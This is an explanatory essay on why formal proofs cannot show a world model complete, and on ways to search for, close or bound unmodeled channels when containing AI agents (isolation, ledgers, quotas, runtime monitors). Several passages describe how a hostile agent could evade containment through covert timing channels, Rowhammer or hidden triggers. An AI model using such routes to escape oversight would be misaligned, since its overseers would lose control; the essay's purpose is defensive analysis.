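Cryptographers are an exception, since they routinely look for timing channels. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a check that libcrux's source code follows constant-time rules, including a ban on dividing secret numbers. While verifying the code, his team discovered KyberSlash, a timing leak in several implementations of Kyber, the method on which ML-KEM is based. Those implementations divided secret numbers, and on some processors the time division takes depends on the numbers. The check could expose the leak because someone had included the timing of division in the rules.

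The same check doesn't prevent leaks that come from the processor or the compiler. A compiler may add a branch on a secret to code written to avoid one. In his reply to Symbolic Software, Bhargavan says that Cryspen tries to prevent this through careful coding but doesn't prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks. He advises anyone for whom they are a crucial threat to talk to the company before using libcrux.

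## Can anyone show that a model has left nothing out?

Testing can't settle whether a model is complete. A proof might, but it would need a formal description of everything the real system can do, and we could ask whether that description is complete too.

Coverage requires every change in E, the changes that can really occur, to be in D, the changes the model allows. A proof checker can only work with a description of E, so an engineer has to write one, E*, and prove that every change in E* is in D. If the engineer doesn't know about the job that copies x into p, it will be missing from both E* and D, and the proof will still succeed. We would also need to know that E* includes everything in E, which is the problem we started with. A third description would have the same weakness, so eventually somebody has to rely on another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the server.

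This argument doesn't show that any particular model is incomplete. We may have excellent reasons to think a model covers everything relevant, but those reasons can never consist of proof alone.

### The moon over Greenland

Brian Cantwell Smith presented a version of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The paper begins with a false alarm. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had in fact picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. An early attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea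 telephone cable.

Smith argues that the program could have been proved correct and still raised the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model of the world. If the model has no moon in it, the specification won't mention one, and the proof can still succeed. Smith concludes that the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, which he would call "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". A simulation has the same limitation, because people build it from a model too.

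More careful designers might have thought of the moon, but Smith doubts that care is enough. He imagines a buyer who specifies that a refrigerator must keep its interior between 3 and 6 °C. The specification doesn't account for somebody putting a running toaster inside, turning the refrigerator upside down or unplugging it. To exclude these cases, the buyer has to model the kitchen and the people in it as well as the refrigerator, and there is no obvious place to stop.

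### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. We can establish an algorithm's properties by deduction, but we know how a machine behaves only from experience. He concluded that completely reliable verification of programs was "not even a theoretical possibility".

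Ten researchers wrote a furious letter to the journal, published as *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a goal that nobody held, saying that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They added that his argument would also count against any research that analyses programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that the goal appeared in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field.

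The logician Jon Barwise tried to sort out the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which quoted Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, then pointed out that Hoare had written about executing a program "in any given environment", and that the quotation had left out those four words.

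Under that wording, the verifier must supply the environment before the deduction starts. Barwise replied that the wording is ambiguous, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If Hoare meant the surroundings, Fetzer was right that a proof is impossible, but if Hoare meant the model, a proof is possible and only as useful as the model is accurate.

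Barwise considered this an ordinary limitation of applied mathematics, and thought computers were easier to model than most things because people understand how they work. He was much less confident about modelling a computer's surroundings, and noted that many bugs come from situations and uses the designers failed to anticipate. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

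John McCarthy, who had described the frame problem with Hayes twenty years earlier, drew a similar distinction in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer. He imagines a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. A verifier can prove this from the program's text. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. This depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and "the absence of airplanes not using the system". An aircraft outside the system is an unmodeled channel, and no analysis of the program's text will reveal it. McCarthy thought that safe landing could still be proved within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

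The two sides were closer than the tone of the letters suggests. Fetzer said he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. In an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) described the choice as between a conclusive guarantee and inconclusive evidence, and said the practical issue was how confident we need to be. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against him, later took almost exactly Smith's position when she wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

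### Proving the model against a more detailed one

One response to Fetzer was that engineers can extend a proof downwards. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) proposed verifying a system all the way down to its logic gates. A physical gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference too small to matter.

On the payroll server, an engineer could replace the map from file names to contents with a model of the file system's code that includes links and free space. The engineer could then use a formal description of the processor to prove that the code behaves as modeled. Each step turns an assumption into a theorem that rests on new assumptions about the layer below.

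This is useful when the new assumptions have better support. Perhaps nobody outside the company has tested its file map, but many people run programs on the same type of processor and would notice if it added numbers wrongly. They would be less likely to notice a weakness such as Rowhammer or Hertzbleed, which lies below the level of logic gates.

Modeling a system in more detail also doesn't add anything outside that system to the model. A model of every gate in the payroll server still omits a second server that writes to the same disk, and a perfect model of the Thule radar's circuits would not have included the moon.

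### Allowing for causes that nobody listed

A deliberately loose model can cover effects that its author never thought of. Suppose a model's only assumption is that the temperature in the server room stays below 35 °C. If that is true, a proof that the server works at any temperature below 35 °C covers sunlight, a broken fan and every other source of heat, without the engineer having to list them. The proofs of time protection treat the time a step takes in the same way.

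But the model has to exclude some possible effects. If every action in the toy system could set both x and p to anything, we couldn't prove that p stays the same. If we let actions change only x, we can prove it, but we have again assumed that nothing connects the agent's action to p.

Justifying that assumption may still be easier than listing every job. For example, if p is on a disconnected computer in a locked room, we can be fairly confident that no job on the server changes it, even if we don't know what jobs the server runs. The advantage of a loose model is that it replaces a list of causes with a limit on what any cause can do, which an engineer may be able to check or enforce.

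The model also covers only what its terms can describe. A model with just x and p can allow every pair of values and still be unable to represent a late payment. Thompson's analysis of his evolved circuit failed because it could represent only influences that travel along wires.

The loosest guarantee requires no information about the world. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses it to refute Fetzer's claim, taken literally, that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it whatever the hardware does, even a program that deletes every payroll file.

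### Starting from the laws of physics

A more ambitious reply is that we already know the relevant laws of physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to formally verify that a model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Physics is unfinished, but the paper argues that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems to make no difference to today's AI systems. The specification could also require the system to stay within the domains where the theories are known to work.

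Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the computations would be immense and suggest building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The model's physical laws would still rest on experiment. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land a man on the moon but cannot explain an electron.

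Even if we knew the laws of physics and had enough computing power to apply them, we couldn't deduce from them what is in the server room. A server with the copying job obeys the same laws as a server without it, so somebody has to find out which one the company owns. Somebody also has to find out that the report links to a payroll file, and that two programs share the bank account. Many of the omissions that matter in software are facts like these, about how people set things up.

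An engineer could avoid measuring every atom by proving the claim for a set of possible arrangements. The engineer would then need evidence that the actual server belongs to that set and that nobody will later change it so that it no longer does. Complete physical laws would remove one important source of error, but someone would still have to inspect the server to establish that the proof covers it.

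### Guaranteed safe AI

The idea of starting from physics is part of a larger proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee based on three things: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

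By their definition, the world model should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. They don't claim to be able to prove that a model does this, but they rank ways of building one on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and effects, and level 4 is the physics-based approach. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Few useful claims about payroll files could reach level 5, since the copying job exists in some possible worlds.

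They propose several ways to deal with uncertainty about the model. The simplest is to put a number on it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, however the earlier steps went. If we can prove that an agent is safe for n steps in the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1% guarantees a probability of only about 37%. To guarantee 99%, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000.

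An engineer would have trouble justifying such a small number. If errors came from a sensor that occasionally misreads, the engineer could measure how often that happens. But the copying job is either on the server or not, and if it is, the model may be wrong every time the agent changes x. The engineer would have to use judgement to estimate the chance that the server has a kind of job nobody has thought of. The formula only shows how that estimate affects the guarantee.

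Another method is to use many models and weight them by how well they fit the data. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this partly because a single learned model is often confidently wrong in new situations. Weighting many models helps when their predictions differ on something that matters. But if none of them includes a copying job, the weighted combination gives the job no probability.

For people and other things that are hard to predict, they suggest using sets of possible behaviours without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in the set. For example, the model might assume that the payroll clerk could open or edit any payroll file at any time. This loose modelling, described above, works as long as the clerk does nothing outside the set, such as installing a new program.

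Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI needs to understand only one working route to change the payroll files, while a proof that it can't change them has to cover every route. They also point out that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and this is probably their best argument, although people can also state their assumptions without proving anything from them.

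### What the proposal's critics say

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs, makes two main objections to the proposal to prove AI systems safe. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle usefully. Second, the builders of a world model must still convince people that it matches reality accurately enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

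The objection about parameters is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to verify the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system in which the verifier checks only the AI's output, even if nobody understands how the AI produces it. The Airlock works this way, as do most agent systems that researchers have verified since.

The objection about world models is harder to answer. The two sides have argued about it using the example of a machine that makes DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says microbiology would need something like a thousand years of progress before such a machine could prove that a sequence is safe for humans. Defenders of the proposal reply that they meant a simpler machine, which makes only the sequences on a list that biologists have approved. Proving that the machine follows the list requires no biology, though somebody still has to make sure the list is right.

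In their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also describe an AI that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to check whether the risk from any given sequence is acceptably low. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies only to the second idea.

Other critics argue that a laboratory with a valid proof about a DNA machine still needs to know that the machine on its bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. This requires a physical inspection, repeated whenever somebody has had a chance to alter the machine. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't do such an inspection.

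Defenders accept some of these limits. They would not use the approach for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They have more hope for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, where engineers already have good models. If observations stopped matching the model, the system would fall back to a simpler controller. They argue that the model can be imprecise as long as it over-approximates the world. Critics respond that nobody has shown how to build such a model for a complex setting and still prove anything useful. They also complain that advocates cite powerful general AI to show why the idea matters, but switch to well-understood systems when defending its feasibility.

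In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the laborious work of writing proofs, and Claude agents have since done so in the OSS-Verify project. Modelling hasn't become easier to the same extent. A proof checker rejects a bad proof, so the agent can try again, but no checker detects that an agent's model omits the copying job.

### Does this make proofs useless?

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that nobody can prove a model complete. It doesn't follow that proofs are of little use, and neither Smith nor Fetzer believed that they were. Smith thought that attempting a proof often exposes mistakes because it forces people to spell out their model, and he described the finished proof as "added insurance" on top of real experience. Fetzer denied having called verification useless. He complained that people might rely on a guarantee it could not give.

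Paulson argues that Fetzer's case works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. That worry had some basis, since McCarthy's draft describes the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on particular cases. But the draft also lists ways a verified program can fail, including a broken machine and a faulty compiler. Even seL4's developers still test their kernel. According to Paulson, their tests cover the code that the proofs assume is correct, the configurations that the proofs leave out, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what people expected.

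Incomplete models have greatly helped engineers in other fields. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is slightly too favorable to software, because a proof has no equivalent of a bridge's safety margin. But most of the bugs found in verified systems were in unverified code, which also suggests that incomplete models are useful.

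How much a proof helps depends on how much of the danger comes through routes that the model includes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of damaging the payroll files this year, 9% through ordinary file writes and 1% through everything else. A proof that rules out the file writes reduces the risk to about 1%. If file writes account for only 1% and everything else for 9%, the same proof reduces the risk only to about 9%. The proof is valid in both cases, and we can't tell from the proof which case we are in.

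The proportions can also change once the proof is in place. If the agent damages files only by accident, blocking the file writes probably has little effect on the other 1%. If it is trying to change the files, it will concentrate on the routes that remain. The claim that proofs are of little use is therefore most plausible for a capable, hostile agent on a busy server with many shared services, and much less plausible for a clumsy agent that can take only a few simple actions on its own machine.

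## How can missing channels be found, closed or bounded?

Nobody can prove that a model includes every route from an agent to the payroll files. Engineers can still search for missing routes, close some of them, and limit the damage the others can do.

### Listing what programs share

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic search. The analyst draws a table with a row for each shared resource and a column for each operation. An M in a cell means the operation can modify the resource, and an R means the operation refers to the resource, so the operation's result may depend on it.

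Suppose the payroll server has three operations. The agent's operation, write, replaces the report. A job called import copies each person's hours worked from the report into a fixed-size staff table. The payroll program's operation, pay, calculates everyone's pay from the staff table and saves the payroll file. Both write and pay fail if the disk is full.

| | write (agent) | import (job) | pay (payroll program) |
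|---|---|---|---|
| Report | M | R | |
| Staff table | | M | R |
| Free disk space | R, M | | R, M |
| Payroll file | | | M |

Each cell without an M amounts to a frame axiom, because it means that the operation leaves that resource unchanged.

The agent can influence the payroll program if some row has an M under write and an R under pay. The disk-space row has both, which is how ten million lookups could block a pay rise. A second route takes two steps, and the table doesn't yet show it. To find such routes, Kemmerer adds indirect references. If one operation refers to a resource that another modifies, the first indirectly refers to everything the second refers to. Here, pay refers to the staff table, which import modifies, and import refers to the report, so the analyst adds an R for the report under pay. The agent can change the report, so it can change people's pay by getting their hours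 wrong.

The analyst repeats this step until it adds nothing new. In this example it adds five Rs, and each operation ends up referring to everything except the payroll file. Some of the new entries are harmless. For instance, write now refers to the report, but the agent could only learn from that what it wrote itself. A less obvious entry is that write refers to the staff table. More staff make a larger payroll file, which leaves less free space. The agent can measure that space by writing longer and longer reports until one fails, and so estimate how many people the company employs. Somebody has to examine each entry like this by hand, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

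Kemmerer applied the method to an example with eight file operations. A program that could only read a file could signal to a program that could only write to it, by opening the file so that the other program couldn't lock it. In a real secure device for connecting computers to a network, the method revealed channels that could carry up to 5,000 bits per second. The developers redesigned the device to block or slow those channels.

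The method mostly takes people's time. The table grows as fast as a list of frame axioms, with 40,000 cells for 40 tools and 1,000 properties. The method misses any route through an unlisted row or column. If nobody knows about the import, the table contains no route from the report to anyone's pay. Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis as the design becomes more detailed, because some channels, such as those that work by exhausting a resource, may appear only in the code. The method also assumes that operations never overlap, so it would miss the two agents that each delete one of the last two backups.

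Timing channels are harder to put in a table. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, describes the method as unsuitable for them. Kemmerer does find one, but only after adding a row for a clock and a column for an operation that gives up the processor early. A programmer's recollection on Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, suggests a simpler rule. The programmer describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process soon appeared in another, with a few wrong letters, although the two shared only the machine. The programmer concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because what one process does can make the other wait. An analyst who follows this rule assumes that a timing channel exists wherever the agent and the payroll program share hardware, even if nobody has found one.

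### Testing processors against a contract

Outsiders can't list everything that programs share inside a commercial processor, because manufacturers don't publish the details. They can still test whether the processor leaks more than a leakage contract allows. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, introduced a tool that does this automatically. (This is Christof Fetzer, not the philosopher.)

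Let Contract(p, d) be the information that the contract allows program p to leak when it runs on data d. Let Attack(p, d, c) be what an attacker can measure when the processor starts in condition c. A violation is a case where

Contract(p, d) = Contract(p, d′) but Attack(p, d, c) ≠ Attack(p, d′, c).

Revizor searches for violations as follows:

1. Generate a short random program and many random inputs.
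2. Run the program in an emulator that records what the contract allows to leak, and group the inputs that give the same record.
3. Run the program on the real processor and measure which parts of the cache it used.
4. Report any two inputs in the same group that give different measurements.

The tool compares records with records and measurements with measurements, so nobody has to know how the processor works inside.

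For example, suppose a program loads item y of a list only if y is less than 10, and the contract lets the program leak only the addresses that it properly loads. With y = 20 or y = 30 it should load nothing, so both inputs give the same record. But a modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor loads item 20 or item 30 and then discards the result, but the load leaves a trace in the cache. The measurements therefore differ, and the attacker can learn about y. This is the best-known form of Spectre, a family of processor flaws. Revizor found it in about five minutes on average.

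Other researchers had based their defences on the assumption that a processor doesn't change the cache for a write until it has confirmed that the write should happen. Oleksenko and colleagues also tested this assumption on two Intel processors, and one of them violated it.

Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the tool to test the barriers between virtual machines, between ordinary programs, and between programs and the kernel. They ran almost 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD processors over 88 machine-days and found four new leaks. The most serious let one virtual machine on an AMD processor read, one bit at a time, data that another had recently used. AMD has since released mitigations. Two of the other leaks contradicted AMD's claim that its processors did not have that type of flaw. The tool also showed that an earlier patch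 for a known leak, which Linux's developers had nearly adopted, didn't work.

*Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) describes a tool that writes the contract automatically. It tests the processor against a draft contract, adds a clause for each leak it finds, and repeats until the tests find nothing new. This is useful when the manufacturer supplies no contract. But the resulting contract includes only leaks that the tests could detect, so a proof that relies on it doesn't rule out others.

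The 2021 and 2025 tools look for traces in the cache, so neither would detect Hertzbleed, which works through the processor's frequency. Random programs may also never produce the rare combination of events that some leaks require. Machine time costs little, but an expert has to investigate each violation.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run the agent's write operation 3,000 times, independently and under realistic conditions, and the payroll file never changes. If the true probability of a change is p each time, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

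p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting 3,000 clean trials, which is what it means to bound the rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n clean trials bound the rate at about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. Even 0.1% may be too high, because an agent that writes 10,000 times a day could still change the payroll file about ten times a day.

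The bound applies only to effects that the testers measured. If they compared only the payroll file before and after each write, they have no evidence about disk space or about a job that runs at midnight. One-minute tests would not have caught the drifting controller, however many the testers ran.

The bound also applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as in the tests. Suppose the import job overwrites the payroll file if the report contains one particular eight-digit number. If each test report contains a random eight-digit number, 3,000 tests have a 99.997% chance of missing the problem. But an agent that can read the import script can find the number and use it every time. Similarly, one of the 2025 processor test campaigns found no leaks in 100,000 random programs. That bounds the share of random programs that leak at about 0.003%, but the bound doesn't apply to programs that an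 attacker writes to cause a leak.

Repeating a test can also change the result. In 2021, one processor passed 24 hours of tests against a contract it was expected to satisfy, but Revizor then found a violation when reviewers evaluated the software.

### Removing the agent from the argument

Because an agent can adapt, it would be better to have a guarantee that doesn't depend on which agent is running. Ciliberto and colleagues obtain one from isolation, which they define by three requirements that apply to every tool:

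- Apart from the calls that the Airlock runs for it, nothing the agent does, through any channel, changes the world, the recorded state or the inner workings of a running tool.
- A tool receives nothing from the agent except the call's input, which is fixed when the call starts.
- What happens during a call depends only on the world, the recorded state, the tool's inner workings and that input. It doesn't depend on what the agent is computing.

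The second requirement rules out, for example, a tool that emails a file from a folder the agent can edit. The agent could get approval to send a harmless file and then replace its contents before the tool reads it.

Let E_α(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i can take the recorded state from s to s′ while agent α is running. Let E₀(i, s, s′) mean that the call can do so while none of the agent's processes are running. The isolation lemma is that

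E_α(i, s, s′) implies E₀(i, s, s′), for every agent α.

The same holds for changes to the world. We can prove this by deleting the agent's steps from any run of the tool with the agent present. The first requirement ensures that each deleted step left the world, the state and the tool as they were. The third ensures that every remaining step is still possible without the agent. The shortened run therefore reaches the same world and the same state, so the agent's presence made nothing new possible.

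Engineers can therefore study each tool with the agent switched off. If they establish coverage and fidelity that way, both hold for every agent, so the company can replace the agent with a far more capable one without checking the tools again. This also partly answers the worry that, in Moon and Varshney's framework, a year without incidents is little evidence about a stronger agent.

The difficulty now lies in the words "through any channel". Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or lightweight virtual machine that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. If that container is on the same computer as the tools, the agent could use Rowhammer to flip bits in a tool's memory without making a call. Its computation could also slow a tool down enough to make it time out. Isolation therefore also requires an assumption of completeness, but only about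 one barrier, whereas coverage requires one about every tool. Engineers can strengthen that barrier without knowing each channel, for example by giving the agent its own computer or using time protection.

An isolated agent has no command line, so somebody has to build and model a tool for everything it needs to do. The agent usually still needs an outside connection, because most agents use a language model that runs in another company's data centre, and that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model. Isolation also doesn't prevent approved calls from causing harm. For example, an isolated agent can overload a public query service if its tools let it send enough queries.

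### A payment ledger

When a permitted action has to use something up, engineers can try to bound the total. Ciliberto and colleagues show how to do this for an agent that pays merchants within a budget B. The Airlock keeps a ledger. To make a payment, it first records an amount as reserved, and only then asks the payment provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use card, with that amount as its limit. For payment j, let rⱼ be the amount reserved, uⱼ the limit issued and aⱼ the amount actually charged. At every moment,

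aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved. The contract keeps the total reserved within B, so the total charged stays within B too.

Suppose the budget is $2,000 and the agent is arranging a trip:

| Payment | Reserved | Limit issued | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | $900 | $900 | $850 |
| Flight | $700 | $700 | $0 |
| Tour | $300 | $0 | $0 |
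| Total | $1,900 | $1,600 | $850 |

The airline hasn't charged the card yet, and the connection dropped while the Airlock was requesting the tour's card, so it's unclear whether the provider issued it. Neither matters, because the ledger already counts both payments in full. If the agent now requests $200 for a dinner, it would have to prove that 1,900 + 200 ≤ 2,000, which is false, so the Airlock would reject the call. It would allow a $100 dinner.

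The order of the steps matters. The monitor in *APPA* logs a payment only when the tool reports success, so a lost report can lead to a second payment. Here, a lost report leaves the ledger too high, which is safe. If the Airlock retries the tour, it uses the same identifier so the provider can recognise the repeat.

The argument has two parts. The first is that only the Airlock's own code may ask for cards, and that it must record each amount before asking and never lower or remove an entry. A proof can cover much of this. The second part, the service condition, is that the provider must never let charges under an instruction, including fees and retries, exceed that instruction's limit, and must accept no charge without an instruction. No proof about the Airlock can establish the service condition, because the provider runs its own computers. If the provider lets merchants exceed the limit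 by 10%, as some do for tips, the first three payments could reach $2,090. The Airlock can allow for this by reserving $990 for the hotel instead of $900, but only if somebody knows about the tolerance.

This bound leaves some money unused. The agent has only $100 left to spend, even though merchants have charged only $850, because the spare $50 from the hotel stays reserved. The ledger also leaves out costs that are never charged to this account, such as an advertising fee that somebody else pays because the agent clicked a link.

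### Quotas and limits on leakage

A quota on computing works in a similar way, with the added problem that jobs take time to stop. Ciliberto and colleagues give a formula for it. If the bill so far is b, the jobs cost at most r per minute, and stopping them takes up to h minutes, the contract requires

b + rh ≤ B.

For example, suppose the budget is $100, the bill is $80, and the jobs cost $2 a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop. Stopping them could add $10 to the bill, so the Airlock has at most 5 minutes to start the shutdown before the bill passes $90. A quota that acted only at $100 could let the bill rise to $110.

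Protecting secrets requires a different kind of limit, one on how much information the agent can reveal. Suppose an agent that can read salaries sends one email a day, choosing from eight standard messages and four sending times. An outsider then sees one of 32 possible outcomes, so each email reveals at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Let q be the outsider's chance of guessing the secret before seeing anything. After seeing the email, the outsider can make a different best guess for each of the 32 outcomes. Each of those guesses is the true secret with probability at most q, so the overall chance of being right is at most 32q. If a salary is equally likely to be any of 131,072 amounts (17 bits), three emails raise the chance of guessing it from 1 in 131,072 to at most 25%, and a fourth could reveal it completely.

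Counting outcomes works only if the list of outcomes is complete. If the outsider can see the sending time to the nearest millisecond, and the agent can control it that precisely, there are about 691 million outcomes. One email can then carry 29 bits, more than enough to encode the salary. The limit is also very restrictive, since an agent allowed to write its own sentences can easily put thousands of bits in an email.

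Testers sometimes measure a channel's rate instead of counting outcomes, but the measured rate can be too low because it depends on how well the sender encodes the message. In the timing channel that Kemmerer analysed, the sender holds the processor for a number of microseconds that represents part of the message, and each switch between programs takes a millisecond. Sending one bit per turn gives 998 bits per second, while sending eight gives 6,369. Kemmerer suggests adding noise to a channel as one remedy, but according to the account on Multicians, suitable codes could achieve comparable rates despite the operating system's countermeasures.

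Quotas and leakage limits both have to cover the total over time and across agents, since ten agents that can each leak 5 bits a day can together leak 50 bits a day. A small limit protects people better when it applies to a resource such as disk space than when it applies to information. A program that needs 1 GB of disk space is safe if the agent's quota leaves that much free, but an agent limited to leaking 5 bits can still reveal whether the company is about to dismiss someone, which takes only one bit.

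### Checking the model while the system runs

Another approach is to check during operation whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, does this for machines controlled by software, such as cars and robots. The engineer first proves that a model of the machine is safe. ModelPlex then derives a check from that model. After each step, a computer can run the check on the values measured before and after the step.

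The check tests whether the model allows the observed change. This can be hard to compute directly because the model may include unknown durations and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses logical proof steps to reduce the question to an arithmetic formula over the measured values. It also proves that if the formula is true, the model allows the change.

Suppose a robot cart moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and its controller acts at least every 0.1 seconds. If x is its old position and x′ the new one, measured in metres towards the wall, the model allows any x′ that satisfies

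x ≤ x′ ≤ x + 0.1.

If the cart moves 0.15 metres because the floor slopes, the formula is false. The model has left something out, so the safety proof no longer applies, and the monitor switches to a simple fallback such as braking.

By then the cart may be too close to stop. ModelPlex therefore includes a check that runs before each movement and allows for a limited error in the model. Suppose the cart needs 0.3 metres to brake and might travel up to 0.05 metres further than the model predicts. If it could cover 0.15 metres before the next check, including that error, it must brake now if it is less than 0.45 metres from the wall. The 0.05-metre limit is a new assumption, and a steeper slope could make it false.

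The same idea would catch the unlisted copying job. The model doesn't allow the change from (0, 7) to (5, 5), so a monitor that reads both numbers detects the job the first time it changes p. By then p has already been overwritten, which may be acceptable if there is a backup and nobody has used the wrong value, but not if the payroll program has already paid someone or the agent has emailed a list of salaries.

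Software can sometimes postpone the irreversible part of an action. For example, the server could apply the agent's change to a copy of the files, compare the copy with the model's prediction, and replace the originals only if the two match. Similarly, an email can wait in an outbox until it has been checked. This doesn't prevent effects that occur during the trial itself, such as filling the disk.

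A monitor uses computing time at every step, and it needs sensors and a safe fallback. It misses whatever it doesn't measure, including changes that are undone between measurements. It also can't detect the kind of influence that the refinement paradox hides, because that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and a monitor measures only what happened.

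### Recording the assumptions

Some assumptions remain unproved after all this work. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each condition on which the argument relies. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange theirs as a tree, with the safety claim at the top and each claim branching into the conditions that support it. They also mark whether the parties prove each condition, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk.

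For the payment ledger, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The Airlock records each amount before asking for a card | Proof about the Airlock's code | Airlock's developer |
| Only the Airlock can ask for cards | Review of who holds the passwords | Airlock's operator |
| Charges never exceed a card's limit | Provider's terms and a series of test charges | Payment provider |
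| The agent cannot affect a running tool | Inspection of the sandbox and tests of the processor | Airlock's operator |
| The budget covers every cost the client cares about | Client's own review, with some risk accepted | Client |

The record is most useful when something changes. If the provider starts allowing tips above the limit, the company can look up which contracts rely on the third row and raise the reserved amounts before anyone overspends. Without the record, the person who hears about the new rule may not know that a proof depends on it.

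Naming an owner doesn't make an assumption true. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a promise to answer for a failure settles who bears the consequences, but doesn't replace evidence that the service keeps to its limits. Some failures, such as a leaked salary list, can't be reversed with a refund the way an overcharge can. The record also needs continual updating, because a colleague in another department can add a copying job to the server at any time. An assumption that nobody noticed isn't in the table, so it has no owner to ask about the new job.
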